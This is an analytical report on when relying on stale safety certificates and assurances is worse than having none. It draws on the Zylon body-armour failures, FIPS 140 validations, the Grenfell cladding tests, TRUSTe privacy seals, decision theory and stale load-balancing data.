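# When Outdated Safety Assurances Do More Harm Than Having None

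## What a safety assurance says and how it goes out of date

A safety assurance is a statement, backed by some evidence, that a product meets a safety or security claim. Governments, laboratories and manufacturers issue assurances for body armour, locks, building materials, encryption software, medical devices and, more recently, AI models. Most buyers could not test these products themselves, so they rely on the assurance. It describes one version of a product, tested in one way on one date, but people may rely on it for years. An assurance becomes outdated, or stale, when people still rely on it but its claim is no longer true, or no longer supported by evidence, for the product as they now use it. This report examines when relying on an outdated assurance leads to worse decisions than having none.

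Bullet-resistant police vests are a well-documented example. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), a research agency in the US Department of Justice, sets a performance standard for the vests and runs a testing programme for new ones. By 2005, more than 260 models containing Zylon, a very strong synthetic fibre, met the standard, and police may have had over 240,000 of these vests in use. In June 2003, a bullet went through the Zylon vest of Edward Limbacher, an officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, and badly injured him. *Body Armor Safety Initiative* (Tompkins, 2006) describes this as the first report to NIJ of compliant armour failing against a bullet it should have stopped. NIJ could not work out why the vest failed. It fired 192 shots at vest panels of the same type, half new and half artificially aged, and none went through.

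Limbacher's vest therefore proves nothing about ageing, but the wider tests that followed are better evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005) gives results for 103 used Zylon vests from police agencies. Bullets went through 60 of them, and only four met every criterion for new armour. Moisture and light appeared to break a bond in the fibre's molecule. The sample was not random (28 of the vests were worst cases), and it included only two vests known to be under two years old, one of which failed. Still, a police department that took NIJ compliance to mean its officers' used vests would stop a bullet was relying on tests of new vests.

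### The parts of an assurance

A recent certificate for encryption software shows what an assurance contains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart jointly validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and sign data, against a standard called FIPS 140. By November 2026, their online register, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), listed a module for programs written in Go.

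The claim is that the Go module meets FIPS 140-3, the current edition, at overall level 1. This claim covers only the exact version that passed. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that every entry names that version, part number or release, and that a buyer should check it against what the vendor is offering. The claim is also limited to the evaluated configuration, meaning the settings and surroundings in which the testers ran the product. It holds only in "approved mode" and does not cover the security of keys that come from outside the module. Physical security does not apply because the module is software.

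To support the claim, an accredited independent laboratory tests the module against a list of requirements, and the government programme reviews the result. The list leaves out some things, including the supplier's reliability and supply chain. Testing effort is also always limited. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, recalls a budget of two person-weeks for evaluating a burglar alarm for shops and houses.

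The remaining parts of an assurance are its date and its issuer. The Go entry has an end date of 12 November 2031. Dates on certificates need careful reading because they record when the paperwork finished. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came out in April 2025 with new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) notes that the matching certificate came about 19 months later. The issuer matters because someone chose and paid it. Under several schemes the vendor picks the laboratory, and Anderson describes vendors looking for the most lenient one.

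One form of assurance is an attestation, a producer's signed statement that it follows specified practices, which does not require an outside check. The CE mark on toys in Europe is similar, because the manufacturer applies it to declare that the toy meets the relevant standards.

A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a product or organisation met specified requirements. The Go entry is one, and many more come from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

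A clearance is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device that the agency judges substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. This route is usually known as 510(k). Part of the evidence for a cleared device is therefore its similarity to the predicate.

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The result depends on the model version and on the instructions, tools and safeguards in place during the test. A system card is an AI developer's report on a model's evaluations and safeguards, usually published at release. Because the developer writes it, it is closer to an attestation than to a certificate, even when outside testers contribute.

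### Four ways of going out of date

A safety assurance most plainly goes out of date when the product changes. In 2005 a wall system containing K15, an insulation board from the manufacturer Kingspan, passed a large British fire test. Kingspan changed the board's composition in 2006 but kept relying on the pass. Systems containing the new version failed in 2007 and 2008, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*, which summarises the public inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. Brady, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 20*, calls the later board essentially a different product under the same brand. The public learned that the 2005 pass no longer stood only during the inquiry's hearings. (Kingspan replies that K15 made up about 5% of the insulation bought for the tower, and that the contractors used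 it without the company's knowledge.) Developers also alter AI models after release, sometimes without changing the name. A product can even change without anyone deciding to change it, as the vests did.

An assurance can also go out of date when the product stays the same but its use or its attackers change. Anderson gives the example of a high-security lock. A laboratory in 2000 might have required the lock to resist picking for ten minutes and ignored bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat. Similarly, a modern angle grinder now breaches bank vaults rated for ten minutes in much less time. A change of use can also affect an assurance. If a company moves a validated module to an operating system outside the tested environment, the code is identical but the evidence may no longer apply, so NIST publishes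 guidance on when a validation still holds after such a move.

Sometimes new knowledge shows that the old evidence was never enough. A new Zylon vest in September 2005 was presumably as strong as a new one had been two years earlier. But by then NIJ had stopped accepting models containing the fibre unless the manufacturer could show that their performance would last through the warranty period. Tests on new armour were no longer enough to establish how it would perform after years of wear.

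Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, have a notation that fits this case. They write Conf(*D* | *E*) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence *E* justifies a decision *D*, and they hold that one should act only if

Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*),

where τ(*D*) is a threshold that rises with the stakes. Confidence here is a property of the evidence, so it can fall while the product stands still. It also follows that the same ageing document may be good enough for a minor decision and too weak for a grave one. Research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, has paid little attention to how long evidence lasts: Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating such systems by main concern and found 105 on behaviour and 14 on validity over time.

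Finally, a newer test or standard may replace the old one. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could choose modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2 for new systems, after which the certificates would move to a "historical" list. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change on the day. *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022), from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, describes a smaller, earlier case. Many modules became historical on 1 July 2022 because NIST had tightened its requirements for exchanging keys. NIST had published those requirements in April 2018, so vendors had four years' notice. Products that met only the old standard are suspect if the new one closes a known weakness, but if it mostly reorganises the requirements, the old certificate is nearly as informative as before.

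### False from the start, or always too narrow

Some assurances are wrong from the start. The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower were Reynobond 55 PE, sheets of aluminium around a plastic core, made by Arconic. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes an internal email of July 2006 in which Arconic's UK sales representative admitted that the company had supplied certificates that did not apply to the products it was selling, to see if that would keep customers happy. One of them rested on a 1997 test of a different panel, Reynobond 160 PE. That certificate never applied to the newer panel, so a shorter expiry date would not have fixed the problem.

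Other assurances stay accurate but never covered what the user needed. Anderson gives the example of a certified smartcard used to sign documents such as tax returns. The scheme leaves out the hard problem, which is securing the computer that feeds the card, so the card will securely sign whatever a virus on the computer sends it. Renewing the card's certificate every month would not help, because the certificate would still not cover the computer.

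Real cases mix these faults. The wall in K15's 2005 test was "not representative of a typical external wall", so the pass was too narrow even before it was outdated. According to the inquiry, as reported by Housing Today, Kingspan then obtained a new certificate in 2008 while concealing that the board on sale differed from the one in the test. NIJ's assurance for Zylon vests also looks narrow, because NIJ had only tested new armour, but for years it was reasonable to assume that a vest would keep most of its strength through its warranty. The date at which new knowledge makes such an assurance outdated depends partly on whose knowledge counts. Toyobo, the maker of the fibre, had reported in a technical bulletin revised in 2001 that heat, humidity and light weaken Zylon, and NIJ acted in 2005.

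### Age is a poor guide

An assurance's age can be a poor guide to whether it still holds. The second round of NIJ's tests covered 75 vests, and bullets went through 66% of those under five years old and 67% of those known to be older. Narrower age bands showed no visible trend either, with a failure rate of 88% at 48 to 54 months and 46% at 54 to 60 months. The share of Zylon layers was more informative. The four vests with less than 15% stopped every bullet, while all 11 with 30 to 35% let at least one through. The sample had too few young vests to show that age is irrelevant, and Zylon does take time to degrade. But in this batch, a rule of discarding vests at five years would have done little to separate those that failed from those that passed.

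*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) reports simulations of software that adjusts its own settings. Depending on the environment, 5.3% to 48.4% of verdicts on proposed actions had changed in either direction after a delay of eight simulator steps, and 3.4% to 24.7% of approvals had lapsed. The steps do not represent equal spans of real time.

### Information and permission

An assurance can inform a decision, which is valuable wherever customers cannot measure quality and bad products would otherwise drive out good ones. It can also grant permission to sell, buy or deploy, as FDA clearance does, or a FIPS 140 certificate for a US federal agency. In its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* guidance, NIST treats data as "unprotected plaintext" if an agency requires encryption and the module lacks validation. This is a rule about what the agency may count as protection,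 since certification does not change whether a module encrypts data.

When the FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical, permission to use the modules changed overnight, although the facts about them did not. Under NIST's rules, nobody may cite a revoked certificate as proof of compliance. An agency should keep a module with a historical certificate out of new systems, but it may decide, on its own assessment of the risk, to go on using the module where it already runs. For that assessment, it needs information from a source other than the certificate. With locks and vaults, a product certified in America can keep its official standing long after the evidence for it has stopped being valid. Anderson reports that insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certifications as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant to do so, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

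A sceptical reader can discount stale information. Stale permission is harder to escape, because the rule binds people who no longer believe the document.

### The comparison with no assurance

NIJ told officers to go on wearing their Zylon vests until replacements arrived, since even weakened armour is better than none. Tompkins gives the figure behind the advice: an officer without armour is 14 times more likely to suffer a fatal injury. That compares a vest with no vest. To judge the assurance, the right comparison is with what the same people would have done with no assurance at all. (Comparing it with a perfect, up-to-date assurance would make every stale document look harmful.)

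Without NIJ's approval of Zylon models, some police departments might have stayed with vests of Kevlar, the fibre in NIJ's first field trials in 1975. Some might have asked manufacturers for results on worn vests. Others would have bought the same Zylon vests on the salesman's word, so the approval made no difference to them. A few might have bought no vests, in which case even a misleading approval probably saved lives. Whether an outdated assurance does more harm than having none depends heavily on the quality of the person's own check, meaning any test, inspection or precaution they could carry out instead. Police departments had only a poor check on their vests. NIJ found that a vest's visible condition did not predict its performance, and a shooting test ruins the vest, so a department could at most have shot a few from each batch.

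When an assurance also serves as permission, the alternatives to relying on it are limited to what the rules allow. A federal agency that may not rely on unvalidated modules can choose a different validated module, wait, or do without the system, but it cannot test a module itself and use that instead. An outdated certificate does net harm only if relying on it turns out worse than the option the agency would otherwise have chosen.

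## When relying on old information is worse than having none

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of someone who responds to it correctly. An old certificate therefore does not leave a careful reader worse off on average, because they can act as if it did not exist. The proof assumes that readers take the evidence's age into account, that nobody else reacts to it, and that no rule forces its use. An old assurance does harm only when one of these assumptions fails.

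### Why free evidence should not hurt

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof. Someone has to choose among several acts, and the result of each act depends on which of several hypotheses is true. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its results, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. A person who chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, which gives them

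maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

where uᵢⱼ is the value of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Now suppose the person can first make a free observation, with possible outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. After seeing the outcome they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule and take whichever act then looks best. The expected utility of looking first is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

On average, looking first and then choosing is worth at least as much as choosing now. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each outcome, even if that is the same act every time, while someone who chooses now has to pick one act to cover them all. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to giving each American state the tax regime that most raises its own residents' income, which makes total income at least as high as under any single national regime.

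Certificates are an observation of this kind. Suppose half the products on a market have a fresh certificate and a 2% chance of a serious flaw, while the other half have no certificate and a 30% chance. A flaw costs the user 100, and a check that removes any flaw costs 10. A user who cannot see the certificates faces an average chance of 16%, so they check everything and pay 10 per product. A user who can see them checks only the uncertified products and loses an average of 6 per product. Now suppose the certificates age until the certified products have a 23% chance of a flaw. A user who understands this checks everything and pays 10 per product, the same as without certificates, so the certificates are worthless to this user but do no harm.

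The theorem can apply to an outdated certificate, even though false information can hurt. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* restricts the theorem to true information, and explains what this means with the example of a stranger at a racetrack who offers a tip. The bettor learns only that the stranger said a certain horse is likely to win, which is true even if the stranger is lying. Similarly, someone who reads a year-old certificate learns that a laboratory passed a certain version a year ago. That is still true, and the mistake is to read it as a statement about the product today.

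### A certificate that ages

The same figures show how the harm grows over time. A flaw costs the user 100, and a check costs 10 and removes any flaw. Uncertified products have a flaw 30% of the time, so using one unchecked would cost 30 on average. Users therefore pay 10 to check uncertified products.

A product with a fresh certificate has a 2% chance of a flaw. After that, flaws arrive in sound products at a rate of 2% a month, whether because the product changes or because attackers improve. When the certificate is *t* months old, the chance that the product has a flaw is

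q(t) = 1 − 0.98 exp(−0.02t)

Here 0.98 is the chance that the product was sound at the start, and the exponential is the chance that a sound product has stayed sound since. A user who trusts the certificate expects to lose 100 × q(t). Checking costs 10, so it becomes worthwhile once q(t) passes 10%. At that point 0.98 exp(−0.02t) equals 0.90, which gives

t* = ln(0.98/0.90) / 0.02 ≈ 4.3 months

With other figures, the certificate is worth trusting for t* = ln[(1 − q₀)/(1 − c/L)]/λ months, where q₀ is the chance that a freshly certified product has a flaw, c is the cost of the check, L is the cost of a flaw and λ is the monthly rate at which flaws arise. Doubling λ halves t*.

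The table compares three users. The first trusts the certificate at face value, whatever its age. The second discounts it correctly, trusting it for 4.3 months and checking after that. The third has no certificate and always checks.

| Age of certificate (months) | Chance of a flaw | Expected loss, trusting at face value | Expected loss, discounting for age | Expected loss, no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
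| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.7% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 6 | 13.1% | 13.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 22.9% | 22.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 18 | 31.6% | 31.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 39.4% | 39.4 | 10 | 10 |

At 12 months the certified product has a 22.9% chance of a flaw, compared with 30% for an uncertified one, and it remains safer until nearly 17 months. But a user who trusts the certificate at 12 months and skips the check expects to lose 22.9, while a user with no certificate loses 10. A buyer would therefore be right to prefer the certified product and still check it.

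A certificate that does harm at 12 months did some good earlier. Suppose one new user a month relies on it. Those who arrive in the first 4.3 months save about 17 between them compared with checking, and later users gradually lose that again. If everyone trusts the certificate without discounting, the average loss per user up to age *T* is

100 × [1 − 0.98 (1 − exp(−0.02T)) / (0.02T)]

The average loss reaches 10 at about 8.6 months. If the issuer withdraws the certificate before then, the certificate has done more good than harm over its life, even though nobody discounted it. If it stays in use for two years, the average loss is 22.2.

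These results depend heavily on what users would do without a certificate. Suppose they wouldn't check the product even without one, perhaps because they lack the skill. At 12 months the product has a 22.9% chance of a flaw with or without its certificate, and they lose 22.9 in both cases, so the old certificate does no added harm. It may help if it leads them to buy this product instead of an uncertified one with a 30% chance of a flaw.

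Trusting an old certificate does less harm when the check that users skip is less reliable. If the check finds only half of all flaws, users without a certificate still do it, because on an uncertified product it costs 10 and saves 15. On the 12-month-old product they would lose 21.5, which is 10 for the check plus half of 22.9 for the flaws it misses. A user who trusts the certificate loses 22.9, so the harm from trusting it falls from 12.9 to about 1.5. Police departments were closer to this case because their check on Zylon vests was poor.

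### Readers who ignore the age

A user who reads a 12-month-old certificate as if it were new makes an error that economists call overreaction. Without the certificate they would put the chance of a flaw at 30%. The old certificate justifies lowering this to 22.9%, but they lower it to 2%. They move in the right direction and go much too far. (After about 17 months even the direction is wrong.)

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows how overreacting to information can leave a person worse off than having none. Suppose someone can do nothing, or take a gamble that gains 20 in one state of the world and loses 30 in the other. The two states start out equally likely, and the gamble is worth taking only if the good state has a probability above 60%. A favourable signal should raise that probability from 50% to 56.25%, which is not enough. Someone who overreacts and raises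 it to 62.5% takes the gamble and loses 1.875 on average each time. Without the signal, they would have declined the gamble and lost nothing. For anyone who overreacts, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision.

Underreaction is much safer. Whitmeyer, drawing on earlier proofs, explains that people who move only part of the way towards the correct probability never do worse on average than they would with no information. In the worked example, a sceptical user might settle halfway between 30% and the correct figure. Given a fresh certificate, they would put the chance of a flaw at 16%, check unnecessarily, and pay 10 when trusting would have cost only 2. They would gain nothing from the certificate, but they would be no worse off than someone who never had one. Someone unsure how far to discount an old assurance therefore has good reason to err on the side of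 discounting it too much.

Readers can also go wrong by taking a true statement at face value without asking why they received it. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) gives an example in which a person can bet on state *b*. The states *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the bet wins 1 in state *b* and loses 1 in the others. With no information, the person declines because the bet loses 1/7 on average. Now suppose the person is truthfully told "*a* or *b*" when the state is *a*, "*b*" when it is *b*, and "*b* or *c*" when it is *c*. Taken at face value, each message makes *b* more likely than not, so the person always bets and loses 1/7 on average. Someone who understood the pattern would know that "*a* or *b*" arrives only when the state is *a*.

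When someone relies on an old certificate, the evidence they miss is usually the absence of something. If a supplier normally renews its certificates every year and has not renewed this one, the missing renewal may be more informative than the certificate. Geanakoplos lists failing to notice that nothing happened as a common error. The error is not always harmful, since a reader who overlooks the missing renewal may still treat the product's current state as an open question. It becomes harmful when they assume the product is sound and stop checking.

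Neth adds that Good's proof requires people to be certain that they will revise their beliefs correctly, and few people have grounds for such certainty. Someone who thinks they might misread a piece of evidence can rationally refuse to look at it, even if it is free. Regulators and certification bodies are in a harder position because they decide what other people will see, and Good observed in 1974 that his argument does not cover that choice.

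In the worked example, some users discount the certificate correctly and the others trust it at face value. If the certificate stays in circulation for 12 months, it does more good than harm as long as fewer than about a third of users trust it at face value. If it stays for 24 months, that limit falls to about 5%. The harm from a long-lived certificate therefore depends on how many real buyers discount it, which has to be determined empirically.

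### Other people's reactions

Good's proof also assumes that looking at the evidence does not change the facts that matter to the decision. This holds for a weather forecast but may not hold for an assurance. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a person who must choose a black box or a white box and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. Someone good at predicting behaviour has already put $1 in the black box if they expected the person to look, or $2 in the white box if they did not, and left the other box empty. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely, so they can expect $1 if they take the white box without looking. If they look, they become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by their original estimate. They lose because the predictor responded to the kind of person who looks,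 not because of anything they learn about the weather.

Suppliers and attackers can both adapt to buyers' reliance on a certificate. If buyers look only for the certificate, a supplier has reason to spend money on passing the test and less reason to spend it on the product afterwards. Attackers who know that buyers rely on an old test can concentrate on methods it left out. In both cases, this reliance makes the product less safe than the buyer estimates, so even a buyer who trusts the certificate less because of its age may still trust it too much.

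Buyers also react to each other. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each want to act in line with the true state of the world and also in line with everyone else. Each person has some private information, and they all see the same public signal. Because the public signal is a good guide to what others will do, people give it more weight than its accuracy deserves. If α is the precision of the public signal *y* (one divided by the variance of its error), β the precision of a person's private information *x*, and *r* the weight they put on matching others, their action is

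[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and private information has a precision of 1. With no public signal, the average squared error is 1. A poor public signal, with a precision of 0.1, should get about 9% of the weight, but people give it 33%, and the error rises to 1.56. A good public signal, with a precision of 1, lowers the error to 0.72. So the same kind of announcement can help while it is accurate and do harm once it is not, even though everyone in the model is rational and knows exactly how poor the signal is.

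Morris and Shin find that this harm arises only when people have information of their own. If they have only the public signal, making it more precise always helps. The own check plays much the same role in the worked example, where an old certificate harms only people who could have found out more for themselves. How far the model applies to safety assurances depends on how much buyers want to do what other buyers do. A purchasing officer may well want this, because a bad purchase is easier to defend when everyone else made it too.

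### Rules that remove the choice

Good's argument also depends on the person having the same options before and after the evidence arrives, and in particular being free to ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) extends the analysis to people who are unsure of the probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected value. Information does not harm them if they can follow a constant policy, which means taking the same action whatever they learn. The paper also gives an example with more restricted policies in which information has a value of −½.

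A rule that makes an assurance compulsory can leave users worse off than having no assurance. Suppose a user knows that a 12-month-old certificate leaves a 22.9% chance of a flaw, but the rules require them to accept it and allow no money for a check. They lose 12.9 more than they would with no certificate, even though they know the risk. A rule that requires a certificate but also lets users check need not add to their losses, though it can still do harm if it keeps out a better product that has no certificate.

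### The conditions for harm

Relying on an outdated assurance leads to a worse decision than having none when all of these conditions hold:

1. The chance of a flaw has risen far enough that a check, or some other precaution, is worth its cost. In the worked example this happens at 4.3 months.
2. Users still act as if the assurance were current, because they ignore its age, follow other buyers or have to obey a rule.
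3. Without the assurance, they would have taken the precaution or chosen something better.
4. The precaution works well enough on this product to save more than it costs.

An assurance does net harm over its whole life only if its later users lose more than its earlier users saved. It can therefore harm someone who relies on it today and still have been worth issuing.

### A demonstration with old data

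Computer scientists have studied a case in which old information does worse than none, and they can measure the damage precisely. Large computer systems divide incoming tasks among many servers. With current information on queue lengths, sending each task to the shortest queue would usually be best, but that information is often out of date.

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models this with a bulletin board that shows the length of every queue and is updated at fixed intervals. A server takes an average of one unit of time to finish a task. The main simulations have 100 servers working at 50% or 90% of capacity, and use several strategies for assigning tasks. A task may go to the server with the shortest queue on the board, or to the one with the shortest queue among two or three picked at random. It may also go to a single server picked at random without using the board,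 which is equivalent to having no information. At 90% of capacity, a task sent to a random server spends an average of 10 units of time in the system, however old the board is.

With a fully up-to-date board, joining the shortest queue was the best of these strategies. But even a very short interval between updates made it worse than picking at random, especially when the servers were busy. The same happened in simulations with only eight servers.

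Old information can be worse than none because it crowds tasks onto the same few servers. Suppose that at 90% of capacity the board shows ten idle servers out of 100. About 90 tasks arrive in each unit of time, and until the next update they all go to those ten. Each of the ten receives nine tasks per unit of time and finishes one, so after five units it has a queue of about 40. Meanwhile, the other 90 servers have received nothing and are running out of work. At the next update the board shows a new set of short queues, and new tasks all go there. Mitzenmacher compares this to a supermarket announcing that aisle 7 is now open, after which aisle 7 quickly has the longest queue. Engineers saw the same thing in TranSend, a real system whose queues swung rapidly up and down because it updated its load information only periodically.

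Using less of the information avoids most of this. A task that compares just two random servers still tends to avoid long queues, but the tasks no longer all head for the same place. This strategy beat the others over a wide range of update intervals, but it too fails if the data are old enough. *Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) reports that for one of Mitzenmacher's workloads, choosing the less loaded of two servers beats random choice when the board updates more often than every 36 units of time. At an interval of 100, random choice is twice as good.

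Dahlin's own method accounts for the age of the data. It uses the last reported queue lengths, the time between updates and the arrival rate of new tasks to work out what share of tasks each server should receive so that the queues are level by the next update. When the data are fresh, most tasks go to the servers with short queues. As the data get older, the method spreads the tasks more evenly, until it is almost the same as random choice. In simulations it matched the most aggressive strategies on fresh data and beat existing methods by up to 60% on moderately old data. On extremely old data its performance degraded gracefully, as Good's theorem would lead one to expect from a user who discounts old data correctly.

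Mitzenmacher also simulated what happens when some tasks use a different strategy from the rest. When every task compared two random servers using data exactly 10 time units old, tasks took 6.7 units on average. When a quarter of the tasks instead went to the server that appeared to have the shortest queue, those tasks averaged 10.9 units and the others 8.2, so the change slowed both groups. When the data was only one unit old and 1% of tasks went to the apparently shortest queue, those tasks averaged 2.2 units and the others 3.2. A task could therefore gain by relying on slightly old data in this way, as long as few others did the same.

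### What carries over to safety assurances

The same general pattern applies to safety assurances. Information that is very useful when fresh can be worse than none when old, but people who take its age into account can keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm. Dahlin points out that methods that ignore the age of the data work only if the data happen to be fresh enough. A buyer who never checks the date on a certificate likewise depends on it being recent enough.

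Crowding is mostly not a problem for certified products. A queue grows as tasks join it, but a product does not usually become more flawed as more people buy it. In the worked example, the old certificate harms a single user with nobody else involved. Software is a partial exception, since a product with many users is a more attractive target and one flaw exposes them all at once. Even then, the damage is slower and less certain than in a queue.

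This difference affects which remedies work. Mitzenmacher found that performance improved greatly when tasks used data of varying ages, even if the average age stayed the same, because the tasks no longer all made the same choice and some had nearly current information. Varying the age of certificates would do little for users who trust them blindly. In the worked example, such users would lose an average of 21.0 if ages varied around a 12-month average in the way Mitzenmacher assumed, compared with 22.9 if every certificate were exactly 12 months old. Both figures are more than twice the cost of a check.

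Safety decisions also differ in what people can do without the old information. Servers in these models are interchangeable, so picking one at random takes no effort and works reasonably well. Someone who gives up on an old safety certificate has to pay for a check, find another product or go without, and any of these may be a poor option. Relying on the server results alone would therefore overstate the chance that old safety information is worse than none.

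The server engineer also has better data for discounting old information than someone relying on a safety certificate. Dahlin's method uses the age of the information and the arrival rate of tasks, and it can perform badly if either estimate is wrong. An engineer can measure both within minutes. The age of a certificate is easy to find, but how often flaws arise in a certified product is usually uncertain, and users may not learn of a flaw until it has hurt someone.

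Even a rough estimate of how often flaws arrive can limit the harm. Suppose a user in the worked example believes that flaws arrive at 2% a month when the true rate is 4%. They should start checking at about 2.1 months but wait until 4.3 months. Just before they start, the chance of a flaw is 17.3% and their expected loss is 17.3, compared with 10 for a check. From then on they check, and lose no more than someone who never had a certificate. A user who takes the certificate at face value has no such limit, and their expected loss reaches 39.4 by 12 months.

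## How buyers and users respond to certificates

An old certificate does more harm than none only if people rely on it without discounting it for its age and skip a check they would otherwise have made. Some evidence exists on both behaviors, but most of it is about certificates in general rather than old ones.

### TRUSTe's missing reviews

TRUSTe, a San Francisco company, sold privacy seals that websites could display to show that they met its standards for handling personal information. The sites and apps with a seal included NFL.com and the messaging service WeChat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

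TRUSTe's published rules required every seal holder to recertify each year. The annual review was supposed to catch changes at the site, such as new uses of personal data, a new owner or a move into advertising. TRUSTe therefore understood that its seals could go out of date.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, alleged in its formal complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), that TRUSTe skipped its annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, kept certifying sites whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit. Some of those policies did so until autumn 2013.

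TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC approved the final order in March 2015. The order required the company to pay $200,000 and bans it from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. It must send the FTC detailed annual reports on its certification of children's sites and keep records of that work for ten years.

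TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the missed reviews all involved clients on multi-year contracts. SecurityWeek's *TRUSTe to Pay $200,000 Under Agreement With FTC* quotes him as saying that over 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, so most were reviewed every other year. TRUSTe had corrected the process in January 2013. According to a company statement in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe missed less than 10% of the reviews due, which implies that more than 10,000 were due over the period.

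The FTC did not say how many of the unreviewed sites had stopped meeting the standards, so the case does not establish that the seals did more harm than having none. It does show that readers can discount an old assurance only if they know its age. The seal in each site's privacy policy linked to a page with the seal's validity date. Even a visitor who clicked the seal and knew about the annual review rule would have assumed that TRUSTe had reviewed the site within the past year, when the last review of a site on a two-year contract could have been almost two years earlier.

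### Which sites had the seals

A separate question is whether sites with a seal were any more trustworthy than sites without one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared them using about half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave a different email address to every sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.)

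Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The gap remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and whether it was a .com or a .org. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests than simple sites do.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should make a reader more confident. It should do so only if

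P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In these data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have been more careful on a site with the seal.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven in a typical group of that size. Three is a small number to draw conclusions from, but BBBOnLine was also stricter about whom it certified. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports. BBBOnLine was also slow to issue certificates. It had issued only 631 when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants.

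TRUSTe rejected the findings when Edelman first circulated them. In a blog post, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. The objection to SiteAdvisor has some force, because SiteAdvisor marked sites down for sending large numbers of emails or offering adware, and TRUSTe's website seal restricted neither. A site could therefore keep every promise that TRUSTe had certified and still count as untrustworthy in Edelman's data. In that case the seal was too narrow, and a more recent review would not have helped. Edelman answers that visitors treat a seal as a sign of good business practice in general, whatever its rules cover.

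TRUSTe also responded to Edelman about four sites he had named as certified but untrustworthy. Two had left the programme. A third was still certified, and TRUSTe said the site would have to submit its software to a new scheme. The fourth had never held a seal but was on TRUSTe's customer list because of a database error, so even visitors who checked the list would have been misled.

Edelman attributes the gap to adverse selection, in which dishonest sites are more likely to apply for a seal because they have more to gain from it. But sites might also have become less careful once they had a seal, and a comparison at a single point in time cannot separate the two explanations. Anderson and Fuloria describe the same difficulty with Volvos in *Certification and Evaluation*. Volvos have a reputation for safety, but their drivers have more accidents than average. Bad drivers may choose Volvos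 for protection, or ordinary drivers may feel safer in a Volvo and drive faster. Only the second explanation would mean that an assurance of safety makes people less careful.

The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also rose over time, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 5.4% figure covers only members popular enough to be in the main comparison. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged every site by its recent behaviour. The rise therefore reflects which sites joined and left, and cannot show whether a site changed after it got its seal.

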